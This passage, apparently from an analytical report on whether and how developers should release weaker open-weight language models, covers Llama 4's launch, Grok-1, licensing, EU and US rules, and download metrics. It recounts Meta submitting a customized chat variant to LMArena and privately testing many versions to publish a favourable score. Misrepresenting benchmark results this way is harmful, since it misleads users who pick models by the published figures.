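| Behemoth | About 2 trillion | 288 billion | Beat GPT-4.5 and other closed models on several science and mathematics tests |

Meta also advertised Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it second. LMArena calculates scores from the votes of users, who type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better one. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but many readers took it for the score of the model they could download.

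Users soon noticed that the version on LMArena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the published one wrote much plainer answers. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. The published version ranked 32nd when the site added it a few days later.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published later that month, examined about two million of the site's votes. Several of its researchers worked for Cohere, a rival developer. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the months before the release. A few large companies could do this and publish only the score they liked. Those companies also received far more of the voting data. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. The researchers estimated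 that training on such data could roughly double a model's success on similar questions.

Testing many versions can raise the top score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest will be about 30 points above the average. LMArena replied that versions do differ in quality, so a developer that picks the best one is not just picking the luckiest. This is a fair objection to the estimate of how much luck matters, but it does not help Meta's case, since people could not download the version with the high score.

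The published models disappointed many users for other reasons. Maverick solved about 16% of the tasks on the Aider programming test, compared with 55% for the latest version of DeepSeek V3. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so its claimed limit of 10 million depended on it handling texts about forty times as long. Even Scout, the smaller model, needed a data-centre GPU, which left out hobbyists who had run earlier Llama models at home.

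Some users suspected that Meta had trained on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this and blamed uneven quality on software that other companies had not yet adjusted to the new models. Engineers fixed several such faults, but the fixes did not make Maverick a leading model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different versions for different tests and had "fudged a little bit". LeCun had not run that team and had left the company by then, but his account fits what happened on LMArena.

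Meta never released Behemoth. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training the model, found its performance poor and stopped testing it. By then Zuckerberg had set up a new AI division under Alexandr Wang, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

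Behemoth is the clearest example of why the two decisions need separate accounts. Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours for pre-training Scout and Maverick, on an older chip, the H100. It did not report a total for Behemoth, but its announcement gives enough for an estimate. If the model read 30 trillion tokens and each chip managed the 390 trillion calculations per second that Meta reported, then

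6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ÷ 390 trillion per second ≈ 37 million GPU-hours.

At the November 2026 price of $2.95 per H100-hour, that is $109 million, compared with $22 million for the two models that Meta published. Meta saved none of the $109 million by keeping Behemoth private, but it did get some use from the model, because it had trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's predictions.

Scout and Maverick were the models that took up other people's time. Engineers adapted their software to a new design, evaluators investigated a score that did not apply to the published model, and companies tested the models because of Meta's reputation. Anyone who built on them then had to wait sixteen months for a successor. In April 2026 Lambert still cited Meta as a company that had shifted its focus away from Llama.

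Meta returned to open-weight releases on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights distilled from its larger Muse model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the company back and preferred the simple Apache licence to Llama's old terms. Hugging Face recommended the model for private work on people's own machines, a use Scout had hardly served. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights.

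### When the developer says where the model is weak

Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, which is a narrower claim than the ones for Llama 4. Marshall could see its limits from Meta's own results, in which the model scored below the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Reflection was more direct, saying on its website, according to Huxiu, that Beam came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max but was behind Kimi K3 and other leaders in absolute ability. A company that wanted the strongest open model could rule Beam out in a few minutes without downloading it, while one that needed an American supplier could still consider it.

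Beam ranked only tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to FutureSearch, and Reflection's case for its efficiency had gaps. But Reflection had not advertised a different model from the one it released. The admission seems to have done Reflection little harm, since it had already raised its money and its main customers cared more about having an American supplier than about the model's rank. A developer without those advantages has more to lose from honesty. It may still gain in the long run, because users who have caught a company exaggerating will trust its next announcement less.

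### Pooling the computing power

If several developers each spend $100 million on models that trail, they might do better to train one together. Lambert made this case in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026). He expects the price of a competitive model to rise from millions of dollars to billions, while more companies come to depend on open weights. He doubts that individual developers will keep giving away their best models when they could sell them, and he expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to run into financial trouble if they keep giving theirs away.

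In his proposal, a group of companies would pay for a shared set of open models. Each might contribute a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough joined. For a $2 billion model, that is $200 million or $40 million. The smaller sum is about half the estimated cost of Beam's reinforcement learning. In return, members might help decide things such as model sizes, or get early access to build tools for the models.

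Lambert says his first instinct is to expect a consortium to fail because it has to please many members. One reader replied that members would race to add private improvements to the shared model. Another said that earlier attempts had failed over who governs the project and who owns the results. Lambert still thinks economic pressure will make a consortium unavoidable.

The closest thing to a real consortium so far is Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which brings together several AI developers. Lambert describes it as an attempt to start a consortium with one rich company's money. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* cites a report that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on open models, and warns that other open developers will increasingly depend on its funding. A consortium with fifty members could survive losing one, but this coalition relies on Nvidia, which could withdraw if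 its models began to compete with its biggest customers, if rivals cut into its chip profits, or if it decided to keep a very strong model for itself.

Publicly funded groups have pooled their resources before. BigScience's BLOOM and Switzerland's Apertus both trailed commercial models, though they also had aims that a company might not have paid for, such as support for many languages. Pooling can still produce a weak model, but the groups then pay for one instead of several.

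What a consortium would lose is variety. Suppose each team that tries its own design has a one-in-five chance of finding something that others can use, as Nvidia did with LatentMoE. With five independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If they merge into one team with time to try only two designs, the chance falls to 36%. A merged team could test its ideas at a larger scale, but a mistake such as BLOOM's probably unnecessary layer would affect every member's model. Lambert himself values this variety, and told Turing Post that open models drive a kind of exploration that companies cannot really nurture.

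The calculation assumes that the teams try different things. Five developers that follow the same published recipe with similar data are paying five times for nearly the same work, and they would lose little by merging. A company should therefore be able to say what its own training run would test before it turns down a shared one.

A developer with nothing new to test in pre-training can spend less by reworking a model that someone else has published. The information company Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models this way from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and no more than 368 B200 GPUs at any stage. Even using all of those GPUs for six months would have cost about $15 million at the November price of $9.52 an hour each, a fifth of the estimate for Beam's reinforcement learning. Thomson Reuters considers training from scratch a significant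 economic inefficiency. But its method depends on other companies continuing to publish strong models, and customers that refuse anything of Chinese origin may refuse a reworked Qwen too.

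## Choosing what to publish, on what terms and under which laws

A developer planning a release has to decide who gets the model, which version they get, what comes with it, what the licence allows and when to publish. It helps to decide in roughly that order, because the early answers settle some of the later ones. For example, a developer that gives the weights only to selected researchers needs a contract with each of them instead of a public licence.

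Companies with leading models restrict their releases mainly to protect income or to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. A company with a weak model usually has little income from it to protect and few dangerous abilities to withhold, so copying those restrictions may drive users away with little benefit.

### Who gets the model

A developer can share weights with approved researchers only, as Meta did with its largest OPT model and tried to do with the first LLaMA. Or it can keep the weights and let researchers study the model on the developer's machines, including the internal values that hosted services normally hide. The second option makes a leak much less likely, but the developer has to provide hardware and staff for as long as the studies last.

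Checking applicants costs money too. If 500 researchers apply and an employee spends two hours on each application, at about $200 an hour, the checks cost $200,000. That is worth spending to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it is wasted on a model that no criminal would want. The application form also puts off people who might have spent an afternoon trying the model.

Restricted access still makes sense for a model that is poor at most things but unusually good at one, such as biology. It also makes sense if the developer trained the model on private text, such as customers' emails, and the model can repeat some of it. Better open models do not contain those emails, so they do not reduce the harm of releasing this one. The developer can test whether the model repeats private text by giving it the opening words of many private documents and counting how often it continues them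 word for word.

A developer can publish a report on its model's training and keep the weights private if another open-weight model is at least as good in every respect and the developer has no unusual data or checkpoints to offer.

### Base model, assistant or both

Most companies and individuals want an assistant model. A base model is more useful for research on training and for extensive fine-tuning, because post-training has not narrowed its behaviour. A developer that has both can publish both at little extra cost, and researchers can then compare them to see what post-training changed.

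The commercial reason to hold back a base model is that a rival might build a better product on it, but few rivals would start from a weak one. The safety reason is that a base model has not been trained to refuse requests. This matters mostly for misuse by unskilled users, since skilled users can remove an assistant model's refusals anyway. It hardly matters if the model is weak in every dangerous field.

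Publishing only the base model, as with Grok-1, saves the developer some work but leaves most users with a model they cannot use as it is.

### Grok-1, a bare release

Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok-1 on March 17, 2024. It had 314 billion weights, about a quarter of them active for each token, and was then the largest language model anyone could download. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the published model was the base model from the end of pre-training in October 2023. xAI did not publish the finished version of Grok, which it had offered as a chatbot on the social network X since late 2023.

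Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that the model was a 318 GB download and would probably need about 320 GB of GPU memory. He also noted that xAI had disclosed little about the training data, describing it only as a large amount of text.

Engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, tested the model within days. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, recommended eight A100 chips with 80 GB each to run it. xAI's code was meant to be correct rather than fast, and it was so slow that the engineers tested only three of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

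| Model | Weights | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33.0% | Not given |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25.0% | Not given |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46.0% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Asif and colleagues called the results underwhelming for a model that needed so much hardware. The evidence is thin, because MMLU has only 100 questions each in college mathematics and global facts. A score near 45% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so some of Grok-1's deficit to Mixtral may be due to chance. But Grok-1 would have needed a large lead to justify using about 79 billion weights for each token, six times as many as Mixtral. Both models had the Apache licence, so Mixtral was the better choice for most users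 from the start.

The engineers also gave the models sentences that tend to provoke offensive replies, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. Grok-1 scored 0.355, slightly better than Mixtral's 0.378 but worse than GPT-4's 0.222. GPT-4 had received safety training and Grok-1 had not, so readers can infer little from the comparison about how toxic a finished Grok-1 would have been.

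Other people then did much of the work that xAI had skipped. The developers of Colossal-AI, a toolkit for training and running large models, rewrote the code in PyTorch, the software most AI engineers use. Volunteers added support for Grok-1 to llama.cpp. The search company Perplexity announced that it would fine-tune the model for its own service. A less famous company would probably not have received such help.

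xAI could have improved the release cheaply by adding the finished version, faster code and a page on the training data.

### What to publish with the weights

People often write the missing guides and tools for a strong model, but seldom for a weak one. The developer of a weak model therefore has to supply working code and correct settings, or accept that hardly anyone will run it.

Much of a weak model's lasting value lies in its training data and checkpoints, because a stronger model released without them cannot replace it in some research. Checkpoints are cheap to store. For a model with 300 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up 600 GB and fifty take up 30 TB. At an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte, storing all fifty costs $600 a month, although frequent downloads would add to the bill.

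Training data is harder to publish because the developer often has no right to redistribute it. The developer can instead publish scripts that rebuild the dataset from public sources, as the Apertus team did, or an exact list of the sources and filters. Even a search tool that only shows whether a passage was in the data would let researchers check for memorised test answers.

Candid documentation has the smallest downside for the developer. It should include the model's worst test results, the rivals that beat it, the number of tokens it uses per task, and the experiments that failed. Leading companies keep much of this secret because competitors would copy their methods. The developer of a weak model has fewer secrets worth copying, so it mainly risks embarrassment or an awkward conversation with investors.

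### Muse Spark Open, a release with conditions

When Meta published Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, it supplied far more than xAI had. The model worked with the most common inference programs on release day. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists support for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta also released new code for running the model faster on GPUs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that this code sped up individual operations by from 3% to almost four times. Users would notice the speed of the whole system, though, which rose only 3% on one AMD chip.

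The first Muse Spark came out in April as a closed model, and Meta based the open version on Muse Spark 1.2, from August. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people would run it without the filters used in Meta's own services. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, since a newer closed version was already out. Lambert thought it more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the training lowered the model's Intelligence Index score by only about one point. If the loss is that small, the training is a sensible precaution for ordinary users, although it will not stop a skilled attacker who fine-tunes the model.

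Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its own safety framework, but it promised to publish the full evaluation report later. That order does limited harm with a closed model, because the company can still change or withdraw it. Outsiders should see the results for an open model before its release, while a serious objection can still prevent it.

Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder, a stronger model it had unveiled only days earlier, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta therefore chose to release a model weaker than its best. It can win users and goodwill with one model while it sells the other, whereas a developer whose only model is weak has no better one to protect.

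The release also came with a new Muse Model License, and press accounts disagree on whom its revenue condition affects. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, says that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. In Lambert's account, the limit is $20 million a month across the whole business, and it applies to companies that deploy the model. The two readings give different answers for many companies:

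| Company | Needs an agreement, according to Riley? | Needs an agreement, according to Lambert? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider with $50 million a year | Yes | No |
| Inference provider with $300 million a year | Yes | Yes |
| Software company with $300 million a year that builds the model into its product | No | Yes |
| Manufacturer with $300 million a year that uses the model only internally | No | No |

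Riley's version is more specific, but only the licence text counts, and a company near either limit should have a lawyer read the licence before building anything. The two accounts differ widely, which suggests that custom licences have a practical drawback, since every user has to work out afresh what they mean.

The other conditions could matter more. Products built on the model have to display a label naming it, and the licence's use policy bans military and critical infrastructure uses. Unless Meta makes exceptions, that ban excludes defence agencies and power companies, which are among the buyers most likely to want an American model on their own machines. Beam's Apache licence has no such ban, so Beam can be the better choice for them even though it scores lower.

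Lambert adds that the terms cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so a developer that trains another model on Muse Spark Open's answers cannot be sure what it may do with the new model. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Cautious companies are more likely to obey the terms or choose another model.

Bans on particular uses are hard to enforce once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's earlier open models although their licence prohibited it. A use policy may still give the developer grounds to sue a large company, but it does little against a foreign army or an anonymous criminal.

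### Choosing a licence for a weak model

Companies tend to restrict the models that could earn them money. Meta used the Apache licence for its small Muse Glimmer, much as Alibaba did for its smaller Qwen 3.8. By the same reasoning, a weak model should usually have generous terms. If inference providers would sell $1 million worth of access to it each year and the developer demanded 10%, the developer would earn at most $100,000 before legal fees. Some providers would skip the model rather than negotiate, so the developer would lose users as well as income.

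Apache 2.0 is the most familiar permissive licence, but it was written for software. It grants copyright and patent rights, and copyright may not protect weights at all, since a training program produces them rather than a human author. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, introduced in 2025, addresses this by covering weights, data, code and documentation together, along with any database rights and trade secrets in them.

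| | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Software | Models and everything published with them | Muse Spark Open |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but some larger companies need an agreement |
| Main duties | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Keep the licence and notices | Display a label and follow the use policy |
| Model's outputs | Not mentioned | Free of conditions | Subject to the same terms, according to Lambert |

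Brand and Lambert argue that only OpenMDW really covers weights, and they welcomed Nvidia's decision to replace its custom licence with it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the same month they praised the Canadian developer Cohere for releasing Command A+ under Apache 2.0 instead of a non-commercial licence. The legal doubt about Apache has caused few visible problems, and many companies' lawyers have already approved the licence. A developer that publishes only weights and code can safely choose Apache. OpenMDW makes more sense if the release includes data and checkpoints, although the developer still cannot license text that somebody else owns.

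### When to publish

xAI's later releases show what waiting costs. In August 2025 the company published Grok 2.5, a model from the previous year. Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, reported Musk's promise that Grok 3 would follow. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* points out that Grok 2.5 came with a restrictive, non-commercial licence, unlike Grok-1, and that several Chinese families already led the open models.

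In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk answered "Yes" to a question on X about whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* describes Reddit users complaining, about a year after the original promise, that the weights had still not appeared. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so it would have been a year old even if xAI had published the weights on time, and the best open models usually match a closed model's scores in less than a year.

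A simple estimate shows how fast the value can disappear. If a model gives its users a benefit of b per month until a better open model replaces it after T months, then releasing it d months late leaves a total benefit of

b × (T − d).

If a release brings $500,000 in benefits a month until a better model arrives in six months, releasing immediately is worth $3 million and releasing three months late is worth $1.5 million. If preparing the release costs $2 million, the immediate release brings a net gain of $1 million and the delayed one a net loss of $500,000.

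Leading developers sometimes have good reasons to delay a release. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to give defenders time to repair software. Waiting wouldn't help defenders if the model is worse at hacking than existing open models. Its developer should publish promptly or not at all, unless the release's main value lies in its data and checkpoints. Those lose value much more slowly, so the developer can take a few extra months to document them properly.

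A developer should also avoid announcing a date it may miss. Some users will postpone choosing another model because they expect the promised one.

### The EU's open-source exemption

Licences also affect which legal duties a developer has. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Article 53 gives the developer of such a model four main duties:

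1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The open-source exemption removes the duties to write documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU also does not need to appoint a representative there. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

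To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to obtain separate permission. Kitson presents Meta's release of Muse Spark Open as fitting the exemption. The release seems unlikely to qualify, because the guidelines rule out restrictions like its revenue condition and its ban on some uses. Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW contain neither restriction.

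The exemption saves little work for a careful developer, who would write most of the documentation for users anyway. The remaining duties are often harder for a small team, especially one that kept poor records of its data, though the required summary is much less detailed than a full description of the data.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer has to test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not that capable, and the Commission can also place a model trained with fewer calculations in this class.

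A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to users because developers cannot easily monitor open-weight models afterwards. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code, while Meta has refused to sign it.

### Why the compute line does not follow performance

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before it starts, while test scores arrive late and are easy to dispute. For pre-training, the usual estimate is

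training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. The Swiss team trained Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

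Apertus is below the EU's threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times that threshold. The next table adds two other open models and lists scores on GPQA, the test of advanced science questions. Meta reported the Llama score and the Olmo team reported the others, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Training tokens | Pre-training operations | Above 10^25? | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
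| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | 57.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | 27.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | No | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | About 51 |

Apertus and Qwen took almost the same amount of computing to train, but Qwen scored more than twice as high. Olmo scored higher than Llama with about a thirtieth of the computing. Training methods and data improved between 2024 and 2025, and both Olmo and Qwen were trained to reason at length before answering. In a more extreme case, Meta used about 5.2 × 10^25 operations to pre-train Behemoth and still found the model too poor to publish.

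The formula also leaves out post-training, which the Commission's guidelines count. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold, but Reflection then used about 7 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot tell whether each chip averaged closer to 200 trillion operations per second, which would bring the total to 8.4 × 10^24, or 400 trillion, which would bring it to 1.3 × 10^25 and put Beam over the threshold.

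The threshold can therefore cover a weak model trained inefficiently and miss a stronger one. A developer with a weak model above the threshold should use its right to contest the classification and send the Commission its test results. Those results need to cover dangerous skills separately, because a low general score would not be enough on its own.

### Rules in the United States and China

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law against publishing model weights. NTIA concluded in a 2024 study that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds of concern, and act if necessary. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

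Some narrower rules do affect developers. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and every model in the table above falls below it. TechCentral reported in October 2026 that the federal government has also barred its agencies from using DeepSeek. Purchasing rules like this leave everyone else free to download the weights, but they create demand for American models that trail the Chinese ones.

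Three major bills were before Congress or in draft by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and all would let the government block dangerous models. The government could use this power against a closed model at any time, but against an open one only before publication. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is early enough to block an open one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could be especially hard on developers of open weights, who cannot repair copies on other people's machines. How hard would depend largely on whether they were also liable for models that someone else had altered.

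For a developer with a weak model, the most important part of a final law would be its definition of an advanced model. If Congress based the definition on training compute alone, it would have the same flaw as the EU's threshold. If Congress based it on tests of dangerous abilities, most trailing models would avoid the strictest rules, although small developers might need help paying for the tests.

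China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and cover services built on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues observe that these rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities. Since September 2025, China has also required online services to label AI-made content with both visible and hidden marks. These requirements apply mostly to companies that offer a service to the Chinese public, so an American developer that only publishes weights has few obligations. A Chinese company that uses those weights in an app has to comply, and may choose another model if adding the labels is difficult.

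### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed with a series of tiers. A developer would open a model further only when it had credible evidence that it could control the risks, not because of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Developers, independent evaluators and governments would share the work of testing models, setting standards and enforcing them.

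A staged release might start with a hosted service, move on to approved researchers, and end with public weights. A developer could go through these stages in a few months, fixing problems along the way. For a strong model with uncertain risks, this is much safer than publishing everything on the first day.

Deciding what evidence should be enough is harder. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, and note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tests on the model as released are not enough, but many small developers cannot afford a worst-case study like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

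The stages also can't be reversed, and a leak from an approved researcher can bypass the remaining ones, as happened with LLaMA.

For weak models, the greatest danger is that the scheme will require every developer to prove its model safe. A small university team could spend more on testing than on training, for a model that attackers would ignore. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, and argue that regulators should not treat them all alike. The scheme could let developers release a model publicly straight away if it is clearly weaker than existing open models in every dangerous field and no cheaper to run. Evaluators would then have more time for the few models that might add real risk.

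## Checking afterwards who used the model

After a release, a developer can check whether the people it had in mind use the model. The developer can't see their requests, so it has to rely on public evidence of use, and some users leave none.

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated programs. A test program that fetches the files a hundred times can add a hundred downloads, while a bank that copies the weights once and serves ten thousand employees from its own machines adds one. The count also misses people who get the model elsewhere. Meta, for example, offered Muse Spark Open through three cloud companies as well as Hugging Face (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The organisations with the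 best reason to want open weights, such as a hospital that keeps everything in house, may therefore be the hardest to detect from download counts.

Automated downloads can make an old model look popular. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloaded the smallest OPT model as part of its testing. To limit such effects, they counted one download per user per day, and in some analyses ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation. The one-year limit also removes real long-term use. Pythia's 160-million-weight model had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, but the count cannot show how many came from researchers.

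Many people download a copy that someone else has compressed or converted. Three communities that repackage models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A developer that looks only at its own page will miss these copies.

Small models also get far more downloads than large ones. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 analysis, models with under a billion weights had 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Lambert and Brand correct for size and age with a relative adoption metric:

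RAM = the model's downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days.

Thirty days after release, the tenth-ranked model with 100 to 250 billion weights had about 207,000 downloads. MiniMax M2.1 had 246,000, so its RAM, the ratio of the two, was 1.19. It gained only 126,000 more in the next two months, and its RAM fell to 0.78. In the same period after its own release, the larger gpt-oss model went from 2.7 million downloads to 10.3 million. The metric can show within three months whether interest has lasted beyond the launch, but it still includes automated downloads.

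Likes on Hugging Face are a poor substitute for data on who used a model. In mid-July 2026, *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) listed Tencent's Hy3 with 807 likes and 11,800 downloads, and a coding model called Ornith-1.0-35B with 400 likes and 1.14 million downloads. Hy3 is over eight times as large as Ornith, so many of the people who liked it probably could not run it.

### Derived models

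People who upload a fine-tuned model usually name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count these labels, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and conversions to another file format. A fine-tuned model is better evidence of use than a download, because somebody has put work into it. But the count misses all fine-tuned models that companies keep private, and it can include junk. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a June 2024 jump in Qwen's figures to spam that got past their filter.

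Repackaged copies can inflate looser counts, such as the total number of models derived from a release. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen by summer 2026. The third-largest source of derived models was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. A developer should therefore check how many of its derived models have users of their own.

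### Tokens served by inference providers

Token counts measure how much a model is used, and they don't always match download counts. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen, but their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of those tokens in January 2026 without a comparable number of downloads.

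People may have used Llama even where its figure is zero. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so a trailing model would usually be missing. OpenRouter's data also leave out use on private machines and by customers who go straight to a provider. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data because OpenRouter's users and models are a limited selection, and because the figures favour models that people cannot easily rent elsewhere.

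A high token count can also come from one large customer, or from a model that needs more tokens than other models for the same job. A developer should ask the providers how many customers use the model and how many return each month.

### Citations and reused methods

A citation shows only that a researcher mentioned the model. In the CSET study, fewer than half of the papers reviewed needed the model's weights, so counting citations can greatly overstate how many did. Some papers include a weak model just as a baseline that is easy to beat. Citations also take a year or more to build up, and they miss companies' unpublished research. Reading twenty of the papers and checking which could have used another model is more useful than counting citations.

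No site counts how often methods are reused. The developer has to look for reuse in other teams' technical reports and code, which is how outsiders could connect Kimi K3 with Nvidia's LatentMoE. Closed developers publish little about their methods, so the count will miss some of their reuse. It can also include methods that weren't reused, if two teams took the same idea from an earlier paper.

### How unequal the audience is

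The most careful data on downloads come from Longpre and colleagues, who had Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They studied 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, leaving out those with fewer than 200 downloads. The averages below are based on their total of 2.2 billion downloads.

| Models | Number | Share of downloads | Average downloads each |
|---|---|---|---|
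| Among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week | 2,875 | 49.6% | 390,000 |
| Others with at least 200 downloads | 848,000 | 48.0% | 1,300 |
| Fewer than 200 downloads | 1.03 million | 2.4% | 50 |

Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, but it seems to have misread the study, which took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks.

Other counts show even greater inequality. Of the 348,181 models examined in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024), over 70% had no downloads and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reported that the site had 2.96 million models by August 2026. Of these, 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of the total. These figures do not show a trend, because the methods must differ. Even if every model added since August 2025 had stayed below 200 downloads, the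 share below 200 would have risen only to about 71%, not 85.6%.

Most uploads are not serious releases, so a company can expect its new model to get more downloads than the typical upload. Models of similar size are a closer comparison. GLM 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, both very large models from well-known developers, had 144,000 and 114,000 downloads after a month, and neither matched the tenth-ranked model in its class.

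A model from a less prominent developer may have far fewer downloads at first. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed 1,200 downloads for K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-weight model from the developer IFM, and 410,100 for GLM-5.3. The site listed the same release date for both but gave a seven-day adoption score only for GLM-5.3, so K2-Horizon had probably been available for less time.

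It seems reasonable to guess that a large model outside the leading group would get between 5,000 and 50,000 downloads in its first month. Suppose it gets 20,000, half of them automated, and each real user downloads the files five times. Then 2,000 people try the model. If one in twenty keeps using it, it has 100 lasting users. A modest release of a model like Beam might cost $2.9 million, half of the full budget estimated earlier. To cover that cost, each lasting user would have to gain $29,000 more from the model than from the best alternative. A hospital or a bank might gain that much, but a hobbyist would not.

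Wide use of a model does not prove that its release brought a large benefit, since a million people may download a famous company's model when another would have served them just as well.

### Whether Western models have an advantage

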